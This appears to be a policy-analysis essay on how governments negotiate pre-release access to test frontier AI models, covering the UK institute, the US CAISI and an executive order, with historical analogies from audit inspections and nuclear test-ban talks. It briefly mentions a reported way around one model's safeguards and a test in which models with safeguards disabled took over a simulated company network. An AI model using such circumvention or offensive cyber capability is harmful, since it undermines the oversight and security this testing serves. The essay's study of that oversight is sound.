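In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos and Fable, a related Anthropic model, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That month, the American government restricted foreign access to both models. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, relaying the Financial Times, reports that officials acted after learning of a way around the safeguards, and that Anthropic withdrew its most advanced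 models worldwide for several weeks.

On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations without letting the institute test it first. This broke with recent practice, particularly for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the claim that no company had previously launched a major model without showing it to the institute, but the record of Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicts this.

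Anthropic gave no reason. It announced that it was working with the American government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that the White House had asked Anthropic to leave the institute out, but had no confirmation. A Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release only a week earlier, as ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported.

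In a letter to Parliament in September, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the gap, writing that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) had complained to de Zoete on 7 September that its July request for a meeting with the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

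On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, writes that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. An American official said that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The government wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners.

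A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request was awkward for Prime Minister Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing a leading role for the institute in AI safety.

The official's explanation makes the suspicion about Mythos 5.1 more plausible, but doesn't prove it. If the policy covered every frontier model, it must also have covered GPT-6 Astra, which the institute tested before its public release. American agencies may have finished with Astra in time. In that case, the policy delays British testing, but prevents a test before release only when the launch is close.

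On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its position. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* repeats the newspaper's claim that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Narayan himself credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles, where ministers had met technology executives (Stan, 2026, *UK says it will again test OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The White House has not publicly explained either decision.

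Narayan announced the next day that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not list all the models, so it isn't clear whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. He was "very confident" that the testing would continue, but added that a country relying on other people's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

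### The tests of December 2026

The institute clearly still has deep access to OpenAI's models. On 1 December, it published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards disabled. The models had to take over a well-defended simulated company network, starting without a password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

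The institute listed several limits to these results. For example, the simulated company had no security staff to respond to an attack, and a mistake in setting up the network gave the models an easier start than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still used the findings to advise companies to fix security flaws within hours instead of days. The published results don't establish whether OpenAI provided GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, so they show deep access but not necessarily early access.

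The table lists what has become public about access before release. Much of it comes from people with a reason to present the arrangement favourably.

| Model | Did the institute test it before release? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | Yes | People who spoke to TIME |
| Claude 3 | No | Politico's 2024 report |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | Yes | The companies' launch documents |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Apparently not | Press reports |
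| Gemini 3 | Apparently yes | A question in Parliament |
| Mythos and Fable | Yes | A minister in the House of Lords |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | The Cabinet Office |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | The institute's letter |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | The institute published later tests |

Parliament has had less success than the institute. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wrote a report on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked Anthropic for the full text. The company refused because publishing the redacted parts could help other developers. On 4 December, Byrne asked again and offered to keep the report confidential (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). A second refusal would suggest that Anthropic had some other concern, such as a leak or a precedent for other parliaments.

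### Why the British arrangement is fast and fragile

When Anthropic announced Mythos, the British institute had been dealing with the company for more than two years. Its tests were ready, and both sides had settled who would handle the model and what the company could see. Its head start over ENISA supports the view that much of the delay in a first agreement comes from a lack of trust and the time needed for practical arrangements. The comparison doesn't show that voluntary access is always faster than access backed by law, because only the EU was negotiating its first deal with Anthropic.

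The voluntary arrangement also left Britain with no remedy when access stopped. Anthropic did not have to give the institute notice or an explanation for withholding Mythos 5.1. The institute could hardly retaliate by refusing to test the company's next model, since testing is its job and officials had decided in 2023 that staying friendly with the companies mattered more than confronting them.

The American request was a different problem because it added a third player, and most bargaining models have only two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a British test is worth 4 to a developer and 5 to the institute. The developer believes that ignoring the White House would raise the chance of new export limits by 5 percentage points, and that such limits would cost it 200. Its expected loss is 10, more than the combined gain of 9 from the test, so nothing the institute offers can produce a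 deal, although both sides want one. The threat was believable in September because Washington had imposed similar limits in June. Britain could make a deal possible again only by persuading the American government to withdraw its request, which Narayan reportedly did.

### Would a British law have helped?

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 omission that an institute that relies on voluntary access "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Labour Party had promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and the institute expected legislation to make working with more companies easier. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, acknowledged that protecting relationships with developers is hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime".

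The government has moved slowly. In July 2025, a minister who was asked whether the institute would get statutory powers replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Narayan (2026) wrote to Liam Byrne on 23 September 2026, the day before Politico reported the American request, and said only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

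The argument against a law is that the AI Security Institute could lose the help that makes its tests good. The institute wants to talk regularly with the staff who know a model best, both before and during testing. It also wants the results of the developer's own tests so that it can calibrate its own. A law can require a company to hand over documents and a working model, but it can't easily make engineers volunteer what they know. A developer that resents the law may provide only what the law requires. It may also release fewer models in Britain, whose only leading developer, Google DeepMind, is part of an American company.

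This argument is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. It rests mostly on what officials believed in 2023, and Britain has never tried using legal powers instead. In the EU, ENISA got access to Mythos 5 after the Commission had gained its powers, apparently through a voluntary arrangement. That is only one case, but it suggests that legal powers don't rule out cooperation.

A law would have helped with only some of Britain's gaps. Anthropic and Google decided for themselves when to share Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were for general use, so a duty to submit models before selling them in Britain could have applied. That duty would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. If the White House repeated its September request, a British law would force the companies to disobey one of the two governments or launch later in Britain. That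 would give them a reason to refuse Washington's request, but they might still comply.

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expects this problem to get worse. He says Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy that relies on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". The October reversal is some evidence against his view, but it depended on the goodwill of a government that had changed its mind within three weeks. The institute's skill may protect its access better than goodwill does. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. As long as that is true, keeping models from British testers also deprives the American government and American companies of findings they can use.

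## What delayed agreement in the United States?

Before the US government asked in September for new models to be held back from British testers, its own officials had argued for months over who in Washington should test models. The companies were seldom the main obstacle. By May 2026, five developers had signed agreements with CAISI, the American testing centre. The length of the pre-release review became a public dispute, but it was settled just 12 days after President Trump refused to sign the first version. Deciding which officials the companies should deal with took much longer.

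### Five agreements with the testing centre

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, in August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The start date of the talks isn't public, but the institute was less than a year old, so they can't have lasted more than about ten months.

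MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements to suit its own priorities. No administration can bind the next, so a developer that signs with one may have to bargain again with its successor. In this case the disruption was fairly mild. CAISI seems to have kept testing throughout, and by May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Neither version of the terms is public, so outsiders can't tell which side gained from the renegotiation.

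On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities. NIST says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, but the agreements may not require them to.

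These three companies signed about 20 months after OpenAI and Anthropic, and four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. They may have been waiting to see how testing worked out for the first two, as Kuhn and Gu suggested happens in wage talks. But CAISI may equally have lacked the staff to take on more companies, or only asked them seriously after Mythos. We don't know when the talks started, so we can't count the 20 months as bargaining delay.

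### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

Mythos also prompted officials to draft an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The May draft, which Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints in full, would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". News reports often mistakenly counted the 90 days back from the public release, which could come later still.

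A former official told CyberScoop, in *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, that agencies had needed a lot of "hand holding" from companies in earlier tests but now felt ready to take a model and examine it themselves. Kahn (2026) writes in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that OpenAI and Anthropic indicated they favoured the plan.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some of the invited executives were already on their way. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and the investor David Sacks had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, had reportedly attended briefings on the order earlier that week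 and indicated that he would not oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would work like a licence, slow releases and be easy for a future administration to make compulsory.

Trump said publicly that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Politico also reported that several chief executives couldn't attend the signing. Their absence may have made it easier to cancel, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the order's text changed before Trump signed it on 2 June. The table compares the draft with the signed order, EO 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

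| Term | Draft of May | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Government access before release to trusted partners | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Taking part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Compulsory licensing | Not authorised | Not authorised, in the same words |
| Who decides which models count | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | The same |
| Whom the agencies consult at Commerce | The director of NIST | The commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |

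Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The final number is about four fifths of the way from 90 days to 14. It is only a maximum, and a developer can offer the government a week or nothing, so the number is a poor measure of how much the objectors won.

Judging by the British institute's tiers of testing, 14 days would be enough for automated tests, and 30 days would also allow some manual work. Expert red-teaming after a large jump in capability would have fitted into 90 days but is hard to fit into 30.

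A shorter window would also give testers fewer models to handle at once. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. If all six qualified and each stayed for the full period, testers would have six models at any time under a 90-day window and two under a 30-day window.

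Sacks's warning describes a commitment problem, since nothing stops a later president from making the review compulsory. The draft already contained the clause against licensing, and the signed order repeats it unchanged. Cutting the window from 90 days to 30 does not make that promise more binding, but it reduces what developers would lose if someone broke it, because a compulsory review would probably start from the shorter window.

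Bargaining power helps to explain the 30-day figure. In Rubinstein's model, the side that loses less by waiting gets better terms. Developers could release their models without an order, while officials worried about Mythos wanted one soon. But bargaining power doesn't explain why the president signed late. He could have signed on 21 May if his advisers had agreed on 30 days among themselves. The 12-day delay was therefore probably wasteful, though few people would say it did much harm.

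### A negotiator who can't speak for the whole

In the standard models, each side is a single player that knows what it wants. Robert Putnam pointed out in 1988 that a government's negotiator in international talks also has to bargain with people at home. If they reject the deal, the negotiator breaks a promise without wanting to, which Putnam called involuntary defection. Similarly, a developer that reaches terms with one American agency runs the risk that the agency will be unable to keep them.

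Suppose that access is worth 50 to the developer and the government together, whichever agency does the testing, and that preparing for it costs them 10. The monthly discount factor is 0.95. If everyone knows which agency is in charge, signing today brings 40. Now suppose there is a 40 percent chance that another agency takes over, scraps the deal and starts again in two months, when both sides have to prepare from scratch. Signing today then brings

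−10 + 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 0.95² × 40 = 34.4.

Waiting two months to see who is in charge brings 0.95² × 40, or 36.1. Waiting is better whenever the chance of a takeover is above 28 percent. The developer isn't hiding anything in this example, nor is it optimistic or worried about precedent. It waits because a deal with the wrong agency is worth too little. (The numbers are invented.)

The American government was divided in 2026. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading model evaluations, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new drugs, and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, rebuked him on social media. Yet Semafor reports that officials at Hassett's own council were among those who listened to Musk and the other objectors.

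The rivalry continued after the order was signed. According to a Wall Street Journal report, published in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect. White House officials had also told it to take down the May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. Some in the administration complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI urged officials to protect CAISI's role.

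CAISI was in a weak position to resist. In April, the White House had forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports. The centre's budget had stayed at $10 million for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would double it, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs about $100 million.

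CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported that in October the White House planned to bring three senior officials from CAISSI (formerly CAISI) under its own control. The White House blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that the centre still had no permanent director and was still not publishing its research.

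By Schelling's reasoning, divisions within a negotiator's own side can help the negotiator, who can truthfully say that colleagues won't accept a worse deal. In May, the divisions weakened the negotiators instead, because the insiders they had to persuade wanted less testing than they did.

Internal division best explains the 12-day postponement, and it also explains why CAISI announced agreements that another office then hid. It is less certain whether this division made any developer wait to sign. The companies were also divided, with OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of the draft and the heads of Meta and xAI against it. Musk's xAI had signed with CAISI only 16 days before the cancelled ceremony, so he presumably objected to something in the order rather than to testing itself. Much of the evidence also comes from anonymous officials who had rivals to blame. Some of the reshuffling may have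 been worthwhile, since CAISI's experts may lack the classified information they need to judge a cyber threat.

### The framework nobody outside can read

EO 14409 gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework for reviews. They finished by the 1 August deadline and briefed companies on 4 August. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that day that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details. *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, on the Croatian site tportal, relays an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Both reports can be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final text.

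The White House testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to say whether a review took place or publish its results. Sam Altman of OpenAI volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive".

The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents. In September the government released 132 pages, which revealed very little, as Marcus (2026) complained in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. By November the government was refusing to hand over key documents despite an agreement with the non-profit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

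The secrecy reverses the roles in the screening examples, because here the government has the private information. It knows how it will classify a model, but a developer may have to plan a launch without knowing whether the review will apply. Companies asked for more clarity for this reason. Those that officials didn't brief had even less information when deciding whether to take part.

There are good reasons to keep test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to pass them and criminals could learn from them. Hiding the rules for choosing models and partners is harder to justify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it. It proposes that independent research centres check the benchmarks and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Adding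 an assessor would take more time, though the paper argues that these centres already have the staff, secure buildings and defence contracts.

### Choosing who may use a new model

Developers and the government officially "collaborate" in selecting the trusted partners who get a model early, but the White House had more control than that suggests. By May it had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports that Kahn cites. It did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although British tests found that model almost as capable. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI both needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

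The Commerce Department issued the June order that cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI had apparently tested the model in question a few days earlier, but its findings seem to have had little influence. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes the decision to a struggle between advisers, business leaders and cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic to restore access.

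Under these powers, a developer that could once sell its model while negotiating a review now risks losing foreign customers or having its partner list held up if it doesn't agree. That should make it more willing to sign and to accept worse terms. It also gives developers a reason to distrust the word "voluntary", as Sacks had warned. A developer can't easily tell in advance whether good test results will protect it, since the officials who read the results may not be the ones who decide.

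### One page on self-policing

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises its four layers of protection: internal controls on models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor to assess whether they work, and a committee of independent directors to oversee both.

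The companies wrote that "we believe each company should implement" these layers. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former government negotiator points out that nobody can show that a company has broken a promise about what it believes. The negotiator, who worked for a committee whose agreements with foreign investors had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable, would have struck out both "believe" and "should". The companies say what they "will" do only once, when they promise to meet regularly and set standards.

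The auditor would check a company's controls rather than test what a new model can do. None of the four layers gives a government tester access to a model. The Accord says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time".

Fearon describes parties that sign vague agreements when they don't expect to enforce them. The Accord fits this description, as do the White House commitments of 2023. Signatories have little to negotiate when a text leaves out penalties, dates and the choice of auditor. The bargaining may come later, when a company and its auditor have to agree on what the auditor can see.

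### Are voluntary terms a success?

The case for voluntary terms is that they have given testers access to models. CAISI completed its 40 evaluations without the power to demand a model, and companies often removed safeguards to make the tests more useful. A new law might have taken years, and Trump had just balked at even an order that explicitly ruled out compulsion. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft despite its drawbacks, also argue that the alternative to a voluntary framework was government access through back channels, with officials setting the terms case by case.

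However, nobody has to act on what the testers find. Frazier and Rozenshtein themselves worried that voluntary testing is the most anyone can hope for under this administration, rather than a first step. A developer that ignores the 30-day window breaks no rule, and the public might never find out. Some of the cooperation may not be voluntary, since the same government can restrict a company's exports and approve its customers. If so, threats would explain that cooperation better than the order's gentle wording does.

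The evidence favours a modest version of the first view. American testers get early access to important models, and the agreements survived a change of president. There is much less evidence that the testers' findings change what companies release. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities in the documents they published with their mid-2026 models, but credited CAISI with none. This could understate CAISI's contribution, because its findings may be classified. A fair assessment would require knowing how many qualifying models developers submitted, how many days before release they submitted them, and what they fixed as a result. The government could publish this information without revealing any test questions.

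## What do older disputes over inspections show?

The talks over AI models are recent, and much of what the parties told each other is still secret. Two older disputes, in which one side wanted to inspect what the other wanted to keep private, are easier to judge because we know how they ended. American regulators tried for more than a decade to inspect accounting firms in China and got full access in 2022. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for almost five years about inspections under a ban on nuclear tests, then signed a treaty that did not require any.

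### Auditors and state secrets

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. It works in more than 50 jurisdictions, but China kept it out. Chinese law requires companies to keep records of their business in China inside the country, and laws on state secrets and national security limit foreigners' access to those records, as The Accountant explained. Under rules last updated in 2009, Chinese regulators were also supposed to carry out most of any on-site inspection, according to China Daily.

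The Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing audit papers before American regulators saw them, which would have let them hold back anything they thought too revealing. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the response of the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, that it had faced similar legal requirements elsewhere and still reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities. So secrecy laws alone can't explain China's refusal. But China may have had more to protect than other countries, since the state owned some of the audited companies.

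In December 2012, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, put pressure on accounting firms that couldn't settle the dispute themselves. It began proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks and one other firm for refusing to produce documents. The firms argued that producing them would break Chinese secrecy law. Scarinci Hollenbeck, a law firm, noted the next year that the SEC had had little success in court.

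The two governments did sign some limited deals. In October 2012, China accepted visits at which the Americans could observe but not inspect, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Announces Agreement With China On Production Of Audit Work Papers*. A memorandum of May 2013 let each side request audit documents for its investigations but did not cover inspections. China's securities regulator could also refuse, case by case, papers that it judged "sensitive", Mondaq reported. PCAOB (2013) called the memorandum an important step, but the board later added a note to the announcement saying that China had not cooperated well enough for it to get documents in time. By December 2018, obstacles to inspections affected the audits of 224 listed companies worth $1.8 trillion, according to NASBA, the association of American accountancy boards.

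China could refuse for so long because refusing cost it very little. Its companies raised money in New York whether or not anyone inspected their auditors. Suppose that American listings were worth 10 a year to the Chinese side and that complete inspections would have cost it 3 a year in lost secrecy. Refusing brought it 10 and agreeing would have brought it 7. Unless the Americans could offer something worth more than 3, no deal was possible, however long the talks went on. (The numbers are invented, and they lump together the companies, which gained from the listings, and the government, which cared about the secrets.)

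### The delisting law

President Trump signed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act on 18 December 2020 (Clayton 2020). If the PCAOB found in three consecutive years, starting with 2021, that a foreign government was obstructing its inspections, the SEC had to ban trading in the companies that used the affected auditors. In the example, refusing inspections would bring China 10 a year until the ban began and nothing afterwards, while agreeing would bring 7 a year indefinitely. The law cut China's disagreement payoff, so a deal that had been worse than refusing was now much better.

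The law also required that the PCAOB be able to inspect "completely", so the board's officials could truthfully say they had no authority to accept another partial deal like the one in 2013. This gave them the same bargaining advantage that Schelling's house buyer gains from his bet.

In December 2021, the PCAOB made its first finding of obstruction. PCAOB (2021) counted 15 firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that had signed audit reports for 191 companies, worth about $1.9 trillion. China's position changed within months. In April 2022, four Chinese agencies published draft rules that no longer required Chinese regulators to conduct most of an inspection, although they would still assist (Yang, 2022, *CSRC to revise rules on audit filings of overseas listings*). The same month, China's securities regulator began helping the PCAOB get documents for three new investigations.

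On 26 August 2022, after months of talks, U.S. and Chinese regulators signed an agreement on audit inspections. They kept the text secret, as Davis Polk's *U.S. and Chinese regulators made progress on PCAOB oversight* notes, but the PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) gives its three main terms. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect. Its inspectors would see complete audit papers and could keep what they needed. They could also interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

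The trading ban could not have begun before 2024, so if it had been China's only concern, China should have waited longer to sign. A government that gains from each year of refusal does best to give in just before the ban. But the PCAOB had to review its finding by the end of 2022 and wanted to try out the agreement first. The board made its decision 16 weeks after the signature, and at that pace, a signature after about 10 September would have come too late for the review. Chinese officials may also have expected Congress to shorten the countdown to a ban, which it did in December 2022, from three years to two. A second finding of obstruction that month might then have been enough for a ban.

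The PCAOB credits the law with the breakthrough. The agency has an obvious interest in praising a law that strengthened it, but the dates support its account. A decade of talks had produced very little, and the main Chinese concessions came within nine months of the first finding. Of the causes of delay proposed in bargaining theory, having little to lose by refusing has by far the best support here. The fixed dates seem to have affected when China signed more than whether it did.

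### What the inspectors found

The PCAOB sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to test whether China would honor the agreement. They deliberately picked the kinds of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies, and did not tell the firms or the Chinese authorities which firms they had chosen until both governments had signed it. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) says that the inspectors read thousands of pages and that the Chinese authorities redacted nothing. On 15 December, the board withdrew its finding of obstruction.

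The inspectors reviewed four audits at KPMG Huazhen and four at PwC's Hong Kong firm. They found serious deficiencies in all four KPMG audits and three of the PwC audits, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions (PCAOB, 2023). At KPMG, for example, auditors had relied on data from clients' computer systems without properly checking that the data were accurate and complete (PCAOB, *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP*, 2023). The PCAOB reports that about 40 percent of all the audits it inspected in 2022 had deficiencies.

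These results are less bad than they look, because the inspectors chose audits they considered risky, and none of the four at KPMG turned out to have an incorrect opinion on a company's accounts. The board also said that first inspections in other countries had found similar problems. Eight audits are a small sample, but nothing in them suggests that China had refused access for a decade to hide unusually bad auditing. This is a reason not to assume that an AI developer has a dangerous model just because it refuses access.

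The access seems to have lasted. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, said in December 2022 that China had complied "at least in 2022" (CCH, 2022). Three years later, the PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* still listed no obstruction finding as in effect.

### Twenty inspections a year or three?

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests in Geneva on 31 October 1958. Scientists from both sides had already agreed on the technical basis for a control system. According to a history by the National Academies, the diplomats soon found they disagreed widely about how the system would work in practice. All three countries stopped testing during the talks, until the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961.

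Underground tests caused most of the trouble. An underground explosion shakes the ground like a small earthquake, and seismograph readings at the time did not always show which had occurred. The Americans therefore wanted the right to visit the site of a suspicious tremor. Alexander Akalovsky, who took part on the American side, recalled in an oral history interview (ADST, 2016) that they would accept no plan without on-site inspection because they wanted the ban to be "foolproof".

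The Soviet government thought inspectors would spy, as Khrushchev's remark to Harriman about the mouse and the cheese suggests. It also had recent experience of American spying. In May 1960, a U-2 spy plane's flight over the Soviet Union wrecked a summit in Paris. In November 1961, according to a chronology in TIME, Moscow withdrew its offer of inspections altogether and accused the West of wanting to send "NATO spies".

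The next table tracks how many inspections per year each side would accept. Most figures come from that chronology and a letter from Kennedy to Khrushchev. The last American figure comes from a newspaper report, Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, which describes an offer of about 30 inspections over seven years.

| Date | American demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
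| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4, reportedly | 2 or 3 |

The Americans gave up most of their original demand, while the Soviets never offered more than three inspections. Soviet leaders may have concluded that they only had to wait for the next American concession.

A misunderstanding made matters worse. On 19 December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept some inspections after all, as the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* recounts. He seems to have believed that the American ambassador, Arthur Dean, had already suggested two to four, so he may have thought he was accepting the American terms. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten, and that he himself had hoped for a matching Soviet move. But both sides knew each other's real numbers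 by February at the latest, so the mistake doesn't explain why the talks stayed stuck.

### How four inspections could block a treaty

The gap between three inspections and seven might have been too large to settle by splitting the difference, though it looks small. An invented example shows why. Suppose that seismographs record 60 unexplained tremors a year, five of them secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. The second column gives the chance that they catch at least one test. The third gives the same chance if better seismographs have reduced the unexplained tremors to 25, still including the five tests.

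| Inspections per year | Chance of catching a test, 60 tremors | Chance of catching a test, 25 tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 23% | 50% |
| 7 | 47% | 84% |
| 10 | 61% | 94% |
| 20 | 88% | Almost 100% |

With 60 tremors, seven inspections give inspectors about twice the chance of catching a secret test that three do. If the Americans needed at least seven inspections to trust the ban, and the Soviets would risk no more than three visits by possible spies, then five would have satisfied neither. No treaty of that kind would have left both sides better off than having no treaty, even though both wanted a ban.

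The table also shows why the two sides argued so much about seismographs. With better instruments, three inspections catch a cheat about as often as seven did before. The American government said it needed seven inspections because underground tests of less than five kilotons (the energy of 5,000 tons of TNT) could escape detection from abroad. The Harvard Crimson objected in March 1963 that recent progress in seismology made this demand look unwarranted. The Soviet negotiator, Vasily Kuznetsov, claimed that each country's own instruments could identify every nuclear explosion without inspections, according to the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. On that view, the two or three inspections that Moscow offered were purely a political favour, and better arguments about seismology could hardly persuade it to offer more.

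The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that American officials also disagreed among themselves about how many inspections they needed. Brac (1984), in *Tim Brac Writes On Test Ban Treaties*, argues that Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted substantial agreements, but that factions at home resisted any compromise. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American defence research organisation CNA, lists domestic pressure to resume testing among the problems of the talks, along with technical uncertainty about verification and competition for public opinion. Some of the proposed inspection numbers may therefore have reflected what each leader could defend at home more than what inspectors needed.

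### Leaving out what needed inspection

In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow set aside the question of underground nuclear tests and agreed on a treaty in ten days, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect those tests without entering the other's territory, so neither had to give in on the number of inspections.

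The evidence best fits a commitment problem on both sides. Washington couldn't rely on a promise not to test in secret, nor Moscow on a promise that inspectors would look only for tests. The parties agreed within days on a narrower treaty that needed neither promise, while they were still apart on the number of inspections. This suggests that haggling over numbers was part of the trouble but not the main part.

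The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 also made both governments keener to reduce tension, and the public feared fallout from atmospheric tests. Going without an agreement therefore became worse for both governments, as it later did for China under the delisting law. This may explain why they accepted a narrow treaty in 1963, when they could probably have checked compliance with one just as easily several years earlier.

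The price was that underground testing stayed legal. Brac thinks a complete ban might have held back the development of tactical nuclear warheads.

### What carries over to AI

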